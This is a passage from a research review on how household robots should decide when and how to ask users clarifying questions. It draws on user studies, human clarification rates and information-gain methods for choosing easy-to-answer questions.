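Overall workload was almost the same in all three rounds, so measuring it alone could have missed differences in the specific burdens. Questions during the chore left people with less to recall than questions afterwards, and questions at either time meant they didn't have to decide what the robot needed to know.

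The evidence on interruption is weaker. People rated interruption higher when the robot asked during the chore than when it waited, but the differences across all three rounds were not statistically significant. Delays in the prototype may also have contributed to the higher ratings. One person had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

Of the 18 people, 11 preferred questions during the chore, five preferred questions afterwards and two preferred no questions. One person accepted the interruptions because they would not have to worry later about what the robot had missed. Another preferred to answer afterwards in a comfortable place. A robot that minimised interruptions would therefore not have chosen the arrangement that most of these people liked best.

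A single penalty per question can't represent these differences, but a combined score could vary the penalty with what the user is doing and how much she would have to recall later. The penalty for asking about a mug might be small while she is holding it and large while she is on the phone. The mug order also differs from the questions in this study because the robot in the study could wait until the chore was over, while a robot with a pot of hot coffee needs an answer before it pours.

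### How often people ask each other

Another possible standard is how often people ask for clarification. They do so in about 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation and 11% when one person follows another's instructions, according to figures that Ivanova and colleagues cite from Madureira and Schlangen's *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (2024).

These figures don't give a target for a robot's help rate. The higher one matches the rate in CoDraw, an online game in which one player describes a picture and the other rebuilds it from clip art. The players communicate only by typing. The describer can look at the other player's picture just once, and the other player never sees the original. A robot in a kitchen usually shares the scene with its user, so it might need fewer questions. But it might also need more, because a mistake with hot coffee is much harder to undo than a mistake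 with clip art.

The players made about 8,000 requests in 9,900 games. They most often asked how objects related to each other and where they belonged in the picture. The least common purpose that Madureira and Schlangen list was asking which of several objects the other player meant, as with the mugs.

The percentages are also shares of turns in a conversation, while the help rate is a share of orders or steps. A robot that asked one question about every order would have a help rate of 100%, but if each order led to several exchanges, its questions would make up a much smaller share of the turns. Clarification requests in general also include those from people who didn't hear.

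Even if 11% were the right rate for asking questions, a robot would still have to decide when to ask. Madureira and Schlangen trained models on the drawing games to predict when a player would ask. The models did poorly, though they were better at predicting which objects a question would be about. Training them to choose the player's actions as well helped only a little. So far, human conversations provide a rough frequency for asking, but no rule for when to ask that a robot could copy.

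### Questions that are hard to answer

In the ten-order example, the robot that always asked succeeded every time because its user always answered correctly. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how a robot's choice of question can make a correct answer unlikely. Suppose a robot needs to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. If it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a correct answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

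They also prove that a popular method for choosing such questions gives its highest score to a question whose options are identical. In practice, the method usually misses this useless question only because its search stops at another one first.

Information gain avoids the problem if the robot allows for the user's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | preference)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty about her answer that would remain even if the robot knew her preference, because she might hesitate or choose wrongly. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two answers, so the first term is 1 bit. If the user always answers correctly, the second term is zero and the robot gains 1 bit by asking. The gain falls to 0.53 bits if she is right nine times in ten,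 and to zero if she can't tell the options apart.

Bıyık and colleagues then subtract a cost from the information gain, and the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. The cost can include the time it takes to answer and the number of similar questions the user has already seen. In simulations and a study with a real robot, people found the resulting questions easier, and the robot learned faster. But like APRICOT's method, this one measures how much information the robot gains rather than how useful that information is for the task.

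Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, apply a similar idea to orders such as "bring me a drink". Their method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model finds the possible objects in a photograph and lists their colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations.
2. The system calculates how much a question about each feature would reduce the uncertainty. With a red ceramic mug and a clear glass one, colour and material would each settle the matter and gain 1 bit.
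3. If several features are equally informative, the system picks the one that people remember best.
4. The model turns that feature into a short question, such as whether the user wants the red mug or the clear one.

The researchers surveyed 1,200 people online to find out what people remember. Each person looked at a picture of an object, closed it and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Text and colour generally ranked highest. For cups, colour came first, while material and size came last. AmbiK's most typical choices, such as a ceramic or a glass mug and a large or a small bowl, depend on material and size. A user who knows her own mugs may have no trouble with "ceramic or glass", but a guest calling from the next room might find colour easier.

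The researchers then compared three ways of writing the question, using scenes from a set of 120 they photographed on a university campus. Online participants saw a scene, answered all three questions and ranked them by how easy they were to answer. A vision-language model then used each answer to find the object.

| How the system chose the question | Found the right object | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
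|---|---|---|
| Model wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chose one feature to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, then memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The full method did best on both measures, which supports the claim that a robot can make its questions both easier and more effective. People found questions easier to answer when the model chose one feature than when it wrote freely, but the robot found the right object less often with the one-feature questions. A question can be easy because it leaves out something the robot needs. In one scene with a koala, a white character, a hedgehog and a dog, the full method asked whether the user wanted the grey, white or brown animal, but three colours were not enough to tell all four apart.

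The study doesn't show how much the memorability ranking contributed, since none of the three methods used information gain without it. The researchers selected scenes in which a question about one suitable feature could identify the object, which favours a method that asks about one feature. Some failures may have come from the model misreading a good answer, so the success rates don't directly measure how often people answered wrongly.

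They do show how much the quality of the questions could matter. Suppose the robot that always asks had these success rates on the ten orders in the earlier example. With the best questions, it would complete 8.85 orders on average, more than the 8 for the robot that never asks. With the model's free questions, it would complete 7.94, and with the single features the model chose, 7.37. In both of these cases, never asking would be better even if answering questions took the user no time or effort. Real questions about common sense would probably get better answers, but the example shows why a help rate is not very informative unless researchers also check the answers.

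### Missing evidence from homes

None of these user studies put a robot in a participant's home. Simon's lessons, the tidying study and the KitchenAmbig study took place under controlled conditions, and Terashima and colleagues used photographs from a campus. AmbiK's mix of orders can't show how many of a household's daily orders depend on a preference, and without that number nobody can predict how many questions a robot would ask each day.

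The measurements also don't cover long-term use. In the tidying study, each person took part in a single session of about an hour. Over several months, people might get used to a robot's questions or begin to ignore them. The number of questions should also fall as the robot learns, but Hu and colleagues didn't check whether the information their robot collected was accurate or complete, so they can't say whether the interruptions would have prevented later mistakes.

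As in the KitchenAmbig study, the participants in the tidying study were young, between 19 and 33. Older people might welcome the conversation, or find it harder to hear and answer the robot. The studies also tested one person at a time, so they didn't measure how the robot's questions affect other people in the home, such as a sleeping baby, a guest or a second resident.

The largest gap is that researchers asked people in these studies how much effort a method took or which version they liked best, but not how many wrong mugs they would accept to avoid a question. Always asking beats never asking in the ten-order example when that number is below 0.2, and even well-chosen questions stop being worthwhile above 0.5. Without the number, researchers can't say whether a real household falls below the first threshold or above the second. A home trial could estimate it by letting people adjust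 how readily the robot asks and recording the setting they keep after a few weeks. One participant in the tidying study had already asked for something similar, a way to pause the questions when busy.
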